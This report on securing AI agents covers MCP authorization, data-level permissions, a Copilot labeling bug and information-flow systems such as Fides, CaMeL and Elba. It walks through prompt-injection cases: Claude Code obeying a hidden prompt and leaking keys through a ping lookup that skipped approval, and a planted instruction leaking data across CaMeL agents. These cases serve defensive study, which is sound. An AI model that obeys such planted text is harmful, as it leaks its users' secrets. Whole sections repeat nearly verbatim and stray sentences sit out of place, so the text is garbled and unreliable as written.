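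As Silverlock notes, MCP also does not define which tools a user may call or with what arguments, so others have to set those rules. A request for engineering salaries can carry a valid token for the salary server even when the user isn't allowed to see those salaries, and the server has to detect that itself.

Permissions can also build up during a task. When a client requests an additional permission, it should request its earlier ones again, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. After ten steps, the agent may hold a token with the permissions for all ten. Silverlock's design limits this by setting a ceiling when the task starts, which later requests cannot exceed.

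Some MCP servers can also become confused deputies in the way they ask for consent. A server that connects many clients to an outside service may identify itself to that service with a single ID. The attack described in the security guidance then works as follows:

1. The user approves the server's access to the outside service, and the user's browser stores a record of that consent.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the server and sends the user a link that starts another login.
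3. The outside service finds the consent record for the server's ID and skips the approval screen.
4. The server sends the resulting login code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for access to the user's account.

The remedy is for the server to obtain the user's consent for each client separately before it contacts the outside service.

### Letting the company decide who may connect

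Asking every employee to approve every tool is tedious and makes company-wide rules hard to enforce. An optional addition to MCP gives the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that already handles staff logins. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the sequence, which for the analyst would be:

1. She logs in to the agent's software with her company account.
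2. The software asks the identity provider for access to the salary server.
3. The identity provider checks company policy, such as which team she belongs to, and either refuses or issues a signed grant.
4. The software exchanges the grant for a token at the salary server's own login system.
5. The salary server uses the identity in the token to decide what she may do there.

If the policy excludes the user, the agent never receives a token. InfoQ (2026) reports that the extension is now stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta have adopted it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the same exchange for a server run by an outside vendor. The company's identity provider can approve the connection, and the vendor's login system issues the token.

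This extension is the best standard remedy so far for connecting the analyst to the right servers, but each server still has to translate her identity into permissions, and a server that queries a separate database still has to pass her identity to that database. The extension is also always off by default.

A company with dozens of tools may have several versions of MCP's authentication rules in use at once. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. More changes are likely, since *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announces two releases a year and *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity among the priorities. A company can test its servers by presenting each one with a token issued for another server. Any server that accepts the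 token is not following the current rules.

All of these mechanisms assume that the agent works for one person. But an agent in a team channel may serve both Alice, who is allowed to see revenue data, and Bob, who is not. Running a separate session for each person keeps their permissions apart but prevents them from working with the agent together. Limiting the agent to what everyone in the channel may read is also safe, but each new member can reduce what it may read. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build complete access control for shared agents.

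### One limit in three vocabularies

Suppose every request now identifies the analyst correctly. The company still has to express her limits in terms that each store's controls can apply.

| Store | What its controls refer to | The analyst's limit | What translation can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document index | Labels and other properties of a document | Budgets and contracts for two departments, no board papers | Any property the index does not store |
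| Salary table | Rows and columns | Rows for two departments | The task she needs them for |
| Mailbox | Folders, or a general permission to read mail | The budget folder | The folder, if the credential covers all mail |

Rules about tool calls multiply the work. Progent's rules, for example, apply to individual tools, so two tools that read the same calendar need two rules. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to the data instead. An application arranges its data in a tree, such as years, months and days for a calendar. A permission combines part of the tree with an action:

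```
Year(2026)::Month(June), read
```

Each application also supplies a function that determines which permissions a call needs. If the agent requests all events from January 1 to January 31, 2024, the function returns read permission for January 2024. For websites, a configuration file links parts of the page to the same tree, and AC4A covers the forbidden parts before the agent receives the page. The same permission can therefore apply whether an agent calls the calendar's programming interface or uses its website.

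To decide whether a call may proceed, AC4A subtracts what the user has granted from what the call needs. Let $R_0$ be the resources needed for an action, and $h_1, \dots, h_k$ the resources the user has granted for that action. AC4A calculates

$$R_i = \bigcup_{r \in R_{i-1}} \text{difference}(r, h_i)$$

and allows the call only if $R_k$ is empty for every action involved. For example, if a call needs January and February and the user has granted only January, February remains and AC4A blocks the call. The application's developers write the difference function. It may overstate what is missing, which causes unnecessary refusals, but if it understates what is missing, the agent gets access that nobody granted.

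Sharma and Grossman first demonstrate AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game, where the protected data is the history of earlier games. Without permission, the agent could not list the games. With read permission, it could list them but not delete them, and the delete buttons on the game's website stayed covered. Once the user also granted write permission, the agent could delete games.

The researchers then had an agent book a flight using an Outlook calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. Permission to read the calendar for June 2026 did not let the agent read July or add an event on June 29. Permission to read flight data let it search for flights, but booking flight DL 1847 required permission to create that booking. Reading the credit card details required another permission. The same permissions worked for both the programming interfaces and the websites.

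In these demonstrations, the researchers deliberately triggered the forbidden requests, so the results do not show how often AC4A would make mistakes in a company. Mistakes are most likely to come from the mapping between calls and data, which people have to write and maintain, and which Sharma and Grossman consider the main practical limitation. If the calendar's permission function lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A will allow the call.

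Website mappings are especially fragile. Sharma and Grossman wrote one for Outlook without Microsoft's involvement, but a redesign could break it. AC4A leaves any part of a page visible if it matches no entry in the configuration file, so an entry that stops matching may expose the data it was meant to hide. For programming interfaces, the researchers suggest the safer choice of requiring broad permission for any unmapped call.

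Granting permission for a branch of the tree creates another risk, because the permission covers everything below that branch, including items added later. If the analyst had permission for the whole finance mailbox, her agent could read a personnel folder that someone created next year. To prevent this, the company would have to grant access to the budget folder by name. A permission set on the original data also doesn't apply to copies, such as the salary spreadsheet in the finance mailbox, unless someone maps the original and the copy to the same resource.

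### When a narrow grant becomes a broad one

Restrictions can also be lost when a policy passes between components, even if each component works correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The written policy records both the content and the recipient, but when the system creates a credential for the mail service, it reduces the policy to a general permission to send mail. The mail service confirms that the credential is genuine and would then let the agent send any message to any recipient.

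Suppose the agent has access to 10 documents and an address book with 200 names. The credential allows 2,000 combinations of one document and one recipient, but the user approved only one.

Zhou and Zhang state the general requirement as

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!].$$

Here $P$ is the approved policy, $M(P)$ the credentials and checks that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ everything they allow to happen. The function $\alpha$ translates those effects into the policy's own terms, and $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition requires the policy to permit everything the implementation allows. The mail credential allows sending $S$ to Bob, which is not in $[\![P]\!]$, so the implementation fails the condition even if the agent never writes to Bob.

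An implementation still satisfies the condition if it blocks some permitted actions, although people may lose useful work. If the mail service cannot restrict recipients, the company can put a stricter program in front of it. That program would hold the mail credential and forward a message only if it contains $S$ and is addressed to Alice.

A computer can check the condition automatically if the policy and the tools' effects are both written in a restricted logical language, the translation $\alpha$ never understates what a call can reach, and nothing can bypass the controls. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an "effect contract" that lists the data the tool may read, what it may send and to whom, and what it may change. A program could compare the contract with the policy before the tool runs.

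A contract that omits a forbidden effect would let it through, and one that lists effects the tool cannot have would block legitimate work. Contracts also become outdated. A supplier might update a document tool so that it sends files to an outside service for processing, without changing the tool's name or inputs. The company would have to compare the new contract with its policy before allowing the update. Effect contracts are a proposal for further research, so it is not yet clear how much work they would take to maintain.

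A simpler step, which Silverlock recommends, is to use one vocabulary for operations, data and tasks in all permissions, restrictions and log entries. An administrator comparing the logs can then detect a mismatch, such as the gateway recording "finance/budget" while the mail service records "all mail".

### The Copilot rule that missed two folders

Companies can write a rule that keeps Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing any email or document with a chosen sensitivity label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows such a rule, which excludes everything labeled "Confidential". On January 21, 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using emails it should have ignored. The rule was correct, but Copilot still processed labeled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

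Microsoft's February 3 advisory (CW1226324) blamed a "code issue". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected, although sent messages may contain earlier messages from other people. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10 and expected to finish by February 24. After receiving the fix, Office365ITPros created a labeled message about a fictional "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content.

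According to TechInformed, copies of Microsoft's notices do not say when the defect appeared or how many customers and emails it affected. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorized to see. That is plausible, because the messages were in the users' own folders. But the rule was meant to keep labeled text away from Copilot, and it failed to do so in those folders. This defect allowed reads that a company had forbidden, whereas the fault in Copilot's audit log left reads unrecorded.

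A company cannot inspect Microsoft's code, so reviewing its own policy would not have revealed the problem. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect, told The Stack that such shared services are only as secure as the provider's latest code update. Customers can still test whether their policy works by putting a labeled message in every folder, asking Copilot about each one, and repeating the test after updates. According to Office365ITPros, Sent Items would have been an easy case for Microsoft to test, since people often send confidential messages.

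Testing every route matters because small error rates add up. If a company has 20 routes to its data and each independently has a 99% chance of applying the rule correctly, the chance that all 20 do is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. With 50 routes, it falls to about 61%.

An agent may be able to reach the same document through different tools. A rule that stops the document search from returning a board paper doesn't stop a tool that runs code from opening a copy on the analyst's laptop. Local tools are a common gap because MCP's authorization rules don't cover those that exchange text directly with the client. According to the protocol's security guidance, local tools run with the same privileges as the client, and the guidance recommends confining them to a sandbox.

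Zhou and Zhang review several systems that put the check below the level of individual tools. AgentBound confines the processes that MCP servers run in. ceLLMate intercepts a browser's web requests, so it can block a request no matter which button produced it. ZTAC identifies the object a request refers to before allowing or denying it, then checks that the operation reaches that same object, so a tool can't get approval for one file and open another. These systems cover more routes to the data, but someone still has to translate "budget folder" into the web addresses or files that each system controls.

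### Correct checks on the wrong permissions

Suppose someone in human resources shared a folder of salary spreadsheets with the whole company six years ago and forgot about it. Few employees would come across the folder, but an agent searching for "department costs" could find it in seconds. With every component working as designed, the gate would check the folder's permissions, find that the analyst may read it, and allow the read.

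*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a survey suggesting that such folders are common. Syskit, a security governance company, sponsored the survey and published it in September 2026. The respondents were 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at US and UK organizations with at least 500 employees.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Had deployed or piloted an AI tool on Microsoft 365 data | 76% |
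| Had completed a thorough permission review beforehand | 43% |
| Had SharePoint sites open to all staff | 41% |
| Still made former employees' files available to active users | 35% |
| Had files shared with "Everyone" | 33% |
| Had a formal policy on what agents may access | 22% |
| Let agents inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed them | 9% |

Syskit has a commercial interest in these results, and a site open to all staff may contain nothing sensitive. The survey's findings on how well organizations understood their own permissions are harder to dismiss. While 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4% could produce a complete report for an auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer.

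Labels have similar problems. The Copilot rule covered only items labeled "Confidential", so a confidential email without the label would have reached Copilot even without the fault. A company could block agents from reading anything unlabeled, but at first this might exclude most of its documents. Software can suggest labels based on the text, but it will make mistakes, and someone has to correct the important ones.

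The best remedy is to review permissions before connecting an agent, starting where a mistake would do the most harm. A company could list everything shared with all staff, search that list for salaries, medical information and legal papers, and ask the owners whether the access is still needed. Some content has no owner to ask, and 47% of Syskit's respondents named abandoned teams, groups and sites as a key concern. Office365ITPros recommends a Microsoft feature that hides sensitive SharePoint sites from Copilot, which would protect them during the review.

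An agent also doesn't need all of its user's permissions. If the cost-report agent may read only budgets, contracts and salary rows for the analyst's departments, the forgotten folder is outside its limits even though she can open it. This protects against some mistakes in old permissions even if the company hasn't found them. It would not help if the spreadsheets were in the logistics budget folder, which the agent is supposed to read.

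### A central gateway or a check in every store

A company can enforce its policy at a gateway that all tool calls pass through, or in each database, document store and mail service.

| | Central gateway | Check in each store |
|---|---|---|
| Requests covered | Only those that pass through the gateway | All requests to that store, including those from staff and older software |
| Information available | The task, the agent and its earlier calls | The identity in the credential and the current data |
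| Changing a rule | One place | Every store, in its own language |
| Effect of an outage | Stops or exposes every connected tool | Stops or exposes one store |

The gateway is easier to manage, and it can apply rules that no single store could, such as a ban on dangerous combinations of permissions. But it cannot control what a tool does after a request is approved. Silverlock notes that a remote MCP server has its own data access and external connections. If the gateway approves a request for "logistics costs", the server might fetch costs for every department.

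One way to keep agents from going around the gateway is to give only the gateway credentials for each store. But if the gateway has broad access to every store, an attacker who took it over would have that access too. It is safer for the gateway to exchange the analyst's token for a new one at each request, so that the store can apply the analyst's own limits.

Access checks need not add much delay. OGX's gate added 19 milliseconds to each search. At that rate, a task with 50 tool calls would take about one second longer, which is less than a single call to the model took. The delay could be greater if several components must confirm a change. In Silverlock's design, an agent that reads protected data loses some of its other permissions, and the data does not reach the model until every enforcement point has confirmed that change. The slowest enforcement point therefore determines the delay,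 and if one never confirms, the model does not receive the data.

Outages matter more. A policy service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If the gateway allows every read during those hours, an agent working continuously at 20 reads a minute could make about 10,500 unchecked reads. If the gateway refuses every read, every agent that depends on it stops.

Separate checks do not necessarily reduce downtime. Suppose three stores each have their own policy service, each service works 99.9% of the time, and their outages are independent. A task that needs all three stores can run only $0.999^3$, or about 99.7%, of the time, so it is blocked for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine if all three shared one such service. But a fault in the mailbox's service does not stop an agent that needs only the salary table.

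Silverlock argues that the components that share policy and task information must refuse access when they fail. This is the right default for confidential data, partly because an attacker could otherwise gain access by overloading the policy service. Refusing every read of the staff handbook during a failure would do more harm than allowing an unchecked read, so the company could exempt such material in advance.

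Short-lived tokens can let an agent keep working through a brief outage, because a store can often verify a token's signature without contacting the service that issued it. But if tokens last ten minutes, an employee whose access is revoked may still have it for up to ten minutes. A longer lifetime protects better against outages but makes revocation slower to take effect. MCP's documentation describes revocation through the identity provider as immediate, but in the sequence it sets out, the software contacts the identity provider only to get a new token. So an existing token could keep working until it expires, unless the server also checks for revocation.

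The two approaches work best together. For the analyst's report, the gateway would check that the task is a cost report and request a short-lived token in her name. The salary database would then apply its row rule to that identity. If the gateway wrongly approved a request for engineering salaries, the database would return no engineering rows. But both checks get her departments from the personnel system, so if that system wrongly listed engineering as one of them, both would allow the read.

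Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. Every piece of data carries a confidentiality label, which can be as simple as "public" or "secret". A more precise label lists the people who may read the data. When two pieces of data mix, only people on both lists may read the result. If $R(x)$ is the set of permitted readers of $x$, then anything derived from $x$ and $y$ has the readers

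$$R(x) \cap R(y).$$

| Data in the agent's context | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Budget memo | Analyst, head of HR, finance director |
| Logistics salary rows | Analyst, head of HR |
| Anything the model writes after reading both | Analyst, head of HR |

The supplier email then goes through these steps:

1. The agent queries the salary table. Trusted code around the database tool attaches the label to the rows it returns, so the model has no say in it.
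2. The software around the model adds the rows to the context and recalculates the context's label. The context is now confidential to the analyst and the head of HR.
3. The model drafts the email. The draft inherits the context's label.
4. Before the email tool runs, the enforcement point checks that every recipient is a permitted reader. The supplier is not, so it blocks the email and returns a refusal to the model.

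The third step is cautious because nobody can reliably determine which parts of the context influenced a model's output. The system therefore assumes that all of them did, even though the draft may contain no salary.

A second label records integrity, meaning whether the data comes from a trusted source. One untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted. If the agent opens a supplier's invoice, everything it writes afterward counts as possibly influenced by the supplier.

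The planner hasn't read any of the emails, so its context remains trusted. An instruction planted in one of them could still corrupt the summary, but it couldn't add a recipient.

Fides hides a result in a variable only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can open the variable, but the context then takes on its label. For questions with a limited set of answers, the planner can instead have the quarantined model answer yes or no or choose from a fixed list. These answers leave little room for a planted instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on them.

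CaMeL separates planning from data more strictly than Fides. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's privileged model writes a complete Python program from the user's request before any tool has returned anything. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which sources each value depends on and checks the policy at every tool call. Retrieved data can determine which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one. The analyst's agent searched the mailbox because it noticed an unexplained jump in the salary figures. Under CaMeL, that search would have to be in the program from the start, for example as a branch that runs if overtime has risen by more than 10%. Under Fides, the agent could decide to search after opening the figures.

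Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, the set of office tasks with planted instructions on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the planted instructions. Fides without policy checks carried out 21, and with the checks it carried out none. The ordinary agent also carried out none once it had labels and checks, but it then completed far fewer tasks in three of the four settings:

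They also object that the usual comparison is between an agent that may never ask for help and an unprotected one that, in practice, would need a person to approve its actions.

These tests measure protection against planted instructions much better than protection of secrets. AgentDojo has no confidentiality labels, so Costa and colleagues inferred them, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. They hid data in variables only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential.

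Fides also leaves some indirect leaks open. Suppose the agent opens a supplier's public price page only when payroll is over budget. The request contains no salary, but a supplier who knew the agent's habits could infer from the visit that payroll is over budget. Fides restricts where data goes but does not try to stop outsiders from inferring information from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such leaks would require banning almost every outwardly visible action after a confidential read.

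### What later systems changed

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and many companies now have one agent hand parts of a task to others.

It also completed only 40% to 48% of the users' tasks during these attacks, compared with 67% to 76% without policies.

### When one secret makes everything secret

After the analyst's agent has read the salary rows, the flow rule blocks every email to the supplier, even one that only asks for a delivery date. In this problem, called label creep, labels become more restrictive as data mixes, and nothing loosens them. An agent that works long enough may end up unable to write to anyone except the analyst.

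In a simulation study, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (November 2026) measured how much of this a company can avoid by arranging its agents differently.

They leave the design of safer screens to future work.

### Who may lift a label?

Endorsement makes untrusted data trusted. Declassification is the counterpart for confidential data, and allows the release of information that its label would otherwise block. Without declassification, the analyst could never send the finance director a report based on salary rows, even one that gave only a departmental total.

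## What can still go wrong after a permitted read?

The analyst may read logistics salaries, so the database lets her agent fetch them. Suppose the agent then writes to a haulage supplier to ask why its invoices have risen, and attaches its working notes, which list each driver's pay. No check on reading can prevent this leak, because the read was permitted.

The agent may have attached the notes by mistake, or it may have followed an instruction someone planted in an invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a real attack that used planted instructions against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code followed a prompt hidden in a code file and read secret keys from a settings file. It asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Ping first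 looks up the other computer's name, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server.

A gate could have prevented the supplier email only by denying the agent access to either the salary data or email. Information-flow control lets the agent use both but limits where the salary data may go.

### Labels that follow the data

Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of secure information flow in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. Every piece of data carries a confidentiality label, which can be as simple as "public" or "secret". A more precise label lists the people who may read the data. When two pieces of data mix, only people on both lists may read the result. If $R(x)$ is the set of permitted readers of $x$, then anything derived from $x$ and $y$ has the readers

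$$R(x) \cap R(y).$$

| Data | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Budget memo | Analyst, head of HR, finance director |
| Logistics salary rows | Analyst, head of HR |
| Anything the model writes after reading both | Analyst, head of HR |

The supplier email then goes through these steps:

1. The agent queries the salary table. Trusted code around the database tool attaches the label to the rows it returns, so the model has no say in it.
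2. The software around the model adds the rows to the context and recalculates the context's label. The context is now confidential to the analyst and the head of HR.
3. The model drafts the email. The draft inherits the context's label.
4. Before the email tool runs, the enforcement point checks that every recipient is a permitted reader. The supplier is not, so it blocks the email and returns a refusal to the model.

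Labeling the whole draft is deliberately cautious. The draft may contain no salary, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the system labels the draft as if all of them did.

A separate label records integrity, meaning whether the data comes from a trusted source. One untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted. If the agent opens a supplier's invoice, everything it writes afterward counts as possibly influenced by the supplier.

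### Mistakes and planted instructions need different rules

Costa and colleagues describe two rules that use these labels. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential action, such as sending a message or making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. The permitted-flow rule allows data to leave only if everyone who receives it may read it.

| What the agent tries to do | Trusted-action rule | Permitted-flow rule |
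|---|---|---|
| Email salaries to the supplier by mistake, having read only trusted data | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Email salaries to the supplier because an invoice told it to | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Email salaries to the head of HR because an invoice told it to | Blocks it | Allows it |

The permitted-flow rule limits the damage a planted instruction can do, but the instruction can still take effect. The trusted-action rule stops planted instructions but does nothing about honest mistakes.

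*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adopts the policies that Costa and colleagues used. A tool that sends data may run if only trusted data has influenced the agent, or if everyone receiving the data is permitted to read it (the permitted-flow rule). The first rule assumes that when only trusted data has influenced the agent, a release beyond the permitted readers is probably intentional. But the analyst's agent could still email the drivers' pay to the supplier by mistake. A company that worries about mistakes has to apply the permitted-flow rule to every message.

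### How Fides and CaMeL keep the context clean

If every result went straight into the context, one untrusted email would block most later actions. Two systems from 2025 avoid this by hiding data from the model that plans. Both build on Simon Willison's 2023 design, in which a privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools.

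Suppose the analyst asks for a summary of the three latest emails in the budget folder, to go to the finance director. In Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the emails go into a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name. The planner uses the quarantined model to summarize the variable's contents, stores the summary in another variable and passes that variable to the email tool. The emails never enter the planner's context, so that context remains trusted. An instruction planted in one of the emails could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a recipient to the message.

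Fides hides a result in a variable only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can open the variable, but it then takes on the variable's label. If a question has a limited set of answers, the planner can instead have the quarantined model answer yes or no, or pick one item from a fixed list. Such an answer has little room for a planted instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

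CaMeL separates planning from data more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's privileged model writes a Python program from the user's request without seeing any retrieved data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which sources each value depends on and checks the policy at every tool call. Retrieved data can determine which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one. The analyst's agent searched the mailbox because it noticed an unexplained jump in the salary figures. Under CaMeL, that search would have to be in the program from the start, for example as a branch that runs if overtime has risen by more than 10%. Under Fides, the agent could decide to search after opening the figures.

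Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, the set of office tasks with planted instructions on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent. By their count, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the planted attacks. Fides without policy checks carried out 21, and with the checks it carried out none. The checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but it then completed far fewer tasks in three of the four settings:

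| Tasks completed without an attack (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data therefore lets the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block. In the travel tasks, however, it only made the work harder, because the policy already allowed many tools to run on untrusted data. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables better and raised Fides's travel score to 68%. Some of the remaining failures are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

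Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Kolluri and colleagues say that such defenses, including Fides and CaMeL, reduce task completion by up to 30%. They also object to the usual comparison, because the protected agent is never allowed to ask for help, while the unprotected one would in practice need a person to approve its actions.

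These tests measure protection against planted instructions much better than protection of secrets. AgentDojo has no confidentiality labels, so Costa and colleagues inferred them, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. They hid data in variables only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential.

Fides also allows some indirect leaks. Suppose the agent opens a supplier's public price page only when payroll is over budget. The request contains no salary data, but a supplier who knew this habit could infer from the visit that payroll is over budget. Fides restricts where data goes, but it doesn't prevent outsiders from drawing conclusions from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such leaks would mean banning almost every outwardly visible action after a confidential read.

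### What later systems changed

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, but agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

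The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the database's contents as untrusted, and their programs did not change. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email. The data leaked even though each agent followed its own rules, because nothing marked the text as untrusted once it passed from one agent to the next.

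Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and retrieved data through separate channels, so the receiving planner never reads the data. In a version of AgentDojo for several agents, planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the planted instructions on average, but the applicant attack shows why that isn't enough against someone who knows where the weak point is. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

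*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents Elba, which drops the rule against giving tools to a model that reads untrusted data. The agent writes programs in Haskell, a language whose type system can reject forbidden operations before the program runs, and an existing Haskell library tracks the labels. Each computation has a current label that becomes more restrictive as the computation reads data. The agent can hand a risky read to a sub-agent, which changes the sub-agent's label but not the agent's own. The sub-agent can still use its tools, but only in ways its label allows.

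With policies switched on, Elba completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL. AgentDojo's standard attacks are now much less useful as a test, because recent models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4 resisted all 105 of them with either system, even when the policies were switched off.

The researchers therefore simulated the worst case by making Elba's compromised sub-agents carry out the attacker's instructions directly. Without policies, up to 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, Elba resisted all 735 attacks on each of four models. But it completed only 40% to 48% of the users' tasks during these attacks, compared with 67% to 76% without policies.

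### When one secret makes everything secret

After the analyst's agent has read the salary rows, the permitted-flow rule blocks every email the agent writes to the supplier, including one that only asks for a delivery date. This problem is called label creep, because labels become more restrictive as data mixes and nothing loosens them again. An agent that works for long enough may end up unable to write to anyone except the analyst.

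In November 2026, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much of this a company can avoid by arranging its agents differently. For a task $\tau$ and an arrangement of agents $G$, they define the loss of usefulness as

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau, G) = \frac{\text{tool calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label}}{\text{all tool calls}}.$$

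Suppose the analyst's agent makes ten tool calls and reads the salary table on the third. That call and the seven after it count toward the loss, so the loss is eight out of ten, or 0.8. If the agent does most of its other work first and reads the table on the ninth call, the loss is 0.2. The loss is also 0.2 if a helper agent reads the table and passes its result only to the call that saves the report.

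The simulation involved no language model. It generated random tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls, in which some calls needed the results of others, and in the main tests it spread the calls across five agents. The agents could exchange messages in different patterns, such as a ring, a star with a coordinator in the middle, or a mesh in which everyone can reach everyone. An agent that received or passed on sensitive data took on its label permanently. As a baseline, the researchers used a network with exactly the direct links that each task needed, $G_{\min}$, and calculated the avoidable part of the loss:

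$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{excess}} = \mathcal{L}(\tau, G) - \mathcal{L}(\tau, G_{\min}).$$

With four sensitive calls per task, the star's loss was about 5 percentage points above the baseline and the ring's about 3, while the mesh did about as well as the baseline. Networks with a larger share of the possible links had smaller losses (rank correlation −0.96, where −1 means exactly opposite orderings). Networks with longer average paths between agents had larger losses (correlation 0.87 with ten sensitive calls per task).

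These correlations are less impressive than they look, because they are based on only nine networks and follow almost directly from the assumption that every agent on the route takes on the label. In systems like Fides and multi-CaMeL, a coordinator can pass on a variable without opening it, so a star network would probably do better than the simulation suggests.

Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents reduced the loss in every pattern. Using more agents also reduced it, but a mesh of 20 agents has 190 links to monitor, compared with 10 in a mesh of 5. Even the ideal network lost usefulness, so arranging agents well can't remove the problem.

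Another approach is to establish which data influenced an output. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the part of the context a response depends on, then generates the response again from that part alone. The new response can carry a less restrictive label because the model generated it without receiving the rest of the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests removing or altering an input to measure its effect on the agent's actions, but describes tracking labels through a language model as an open problem.

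### Planning around the labels

An agent can also avoid some blocked actions by accounting for the policies when it plans. Kolluri and colleagues observed that in Fides, the planning model isn't given the rules that its actions will be checked against. In February 2026 they presented Prudentia, which adds each tool's policy to the tool's description and shows the planner the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the planner must give a reason and list the calls it intends to make afterward.

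They measured the benefit by how often a person must approve an action. An agent with flow control asks for approval only when an action fails a policy check, while many ordinary agents ask before every consequential action. The table shows results for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo.

| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
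| Ordinary agent with flow checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark's 97 tasks, and Fides needed 36.8. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%, but that explains little of the difference, since it needed about one approval for every four tasks it completed and Fides needed about one for every two. The size of the gap depends on the model, as the two systems were close with o3-mini.

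Prudentia avoids some approval requests by asking the user to endorse an email, which means marking it as trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential action. Once the agent has read the untrusted email, it would need ten approvals. If the user endorses the email instead, the agent can carry out all ten items, but the user has then vouched for everything in the email, including any instruction they overlooked.

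Kolluri and colleagues assume in their measurements that people approve the right actions. But they warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without reading, and that an attacker may try to manipulate what the approval screen shows. They leave the design of safer screens to future work.

### Who may lift a label?

Endorsement makes untrusted data trusted. Its counterpart for confidential data is declassification, which allows data to be released when its label would otherwise block it. Without declassification, the analyst's agent could never send the finance director a report based on salary rows, even one that gave only a departmental total.

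Permission to read the salaries doesn't entitle the analyst, let alone her agent, to release them. That decision belongs to the person responsible for the data, perhaps the head of HR, or to a procedure that person has approved. A signature on a document isn't enough to authorize the release. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authentication establishes where something came from, not whether it is safe or correct.

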